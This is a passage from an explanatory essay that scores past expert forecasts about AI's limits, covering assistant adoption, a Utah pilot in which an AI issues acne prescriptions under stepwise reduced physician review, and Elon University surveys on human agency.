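Some forecasts about those limits now look wrong. Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, did not expect everyone to have easy-to-use AI assistants by 2035. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the company's other products had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. That is not everyone, but the only skill needed to use such an assistant is typing or speaking a request, and the main barriers left are internet access, cost and government restrictions.

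A scientist at Google predicted that machines would not have commonsense knowledge within ten years. This prediction is harder to score because researchers have no agreed test for common sense. But current systems answer everyday questions in ordinary language and, when working as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They probably could not do this without much of the knowledge the scientist had in mind.

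Jon Lebkowsky predicted that people would not hand decisions about life and health entirely to AI. His prediction has held so far, but a small pilot in Utah has begun to test it. In October 2026 the state allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The company says this is a first for the United States. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has chosen.

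Physicians have less control as the number of patients grows. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription, so the system only supports a decision. From then until the 500th patient, the decision is automated and physicians review it afterwards, so they can correct a mistake but not prevent it. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. If the system wrote 200 prescriptions in a week and a physician checked 20 at random, a single bad prescription would have a 90% chance of escaping review.

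The pilot covers only acne in Utah, and the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so mistakes should usually be mild and easy to reverse. Most acne prescriptions are probably not the kind of decision Lebkowsky had in mind. Steven Sloman, who expected AI to take over routine decisions but not difficult one-off ones, could count the pilot as a success for his forecast.

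The pilot's design still matters for the argument about limits, because the state picked a task narrow enough for the AI it had instead of waiting for one with a physician's general judgment. It also arranged to reduce human involvement in stages. If other regulators do the same for one condition after another, people could lose control of many medical decisions without anyone concluding that AI is as good as a doctor. Patients themselves would lose less control, since they could still decline the treatment or see a physician instead.

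Extending this arrangement to treatments that can seriously harm people, such as blood thinners or chemotherapy, would be the decisive evidence. If AI systems routinely start such treatments by 2035 and physicians check only a sample, machines' limits will not have kept people in charge. If the systems perform better than physicians but regulators still require a physician's approval, people will have stayed in charge for other reasons, such as liability or professional resistance.

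### The later canvasses

For *Being Human in 2035*, published in April 2025, Elon University's centre surveyed about 300 experts on how AI might change 12 human traits and abilities over the following decade. They were more likely to expect harm than benefit for nine of the 12, including people's sense of agency. But decision-making and problem-solving was one of the three for which they expected more benefit than harm. These answers suggest that AI may help people make better decisions while weakening their sense that the decisions are their own.

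This result does not show a rise or fall from the 56% of 2022, because the questions differed. The 2022 question was about how companies would design systems, and the later one was about what would happen to people. Someone could expect well-designed controls and still expect people's sense of agency to weaken because they rarely use those controls. The 2022 question also allowed only yes or no answers, unlike the later one. The centre's 2026 canvass moved further from the 2022 question, to human resilience in a world with more AI. A different self-selected group also replied each time, so even identical questions could have produced different percentages without anyone changing their mind.
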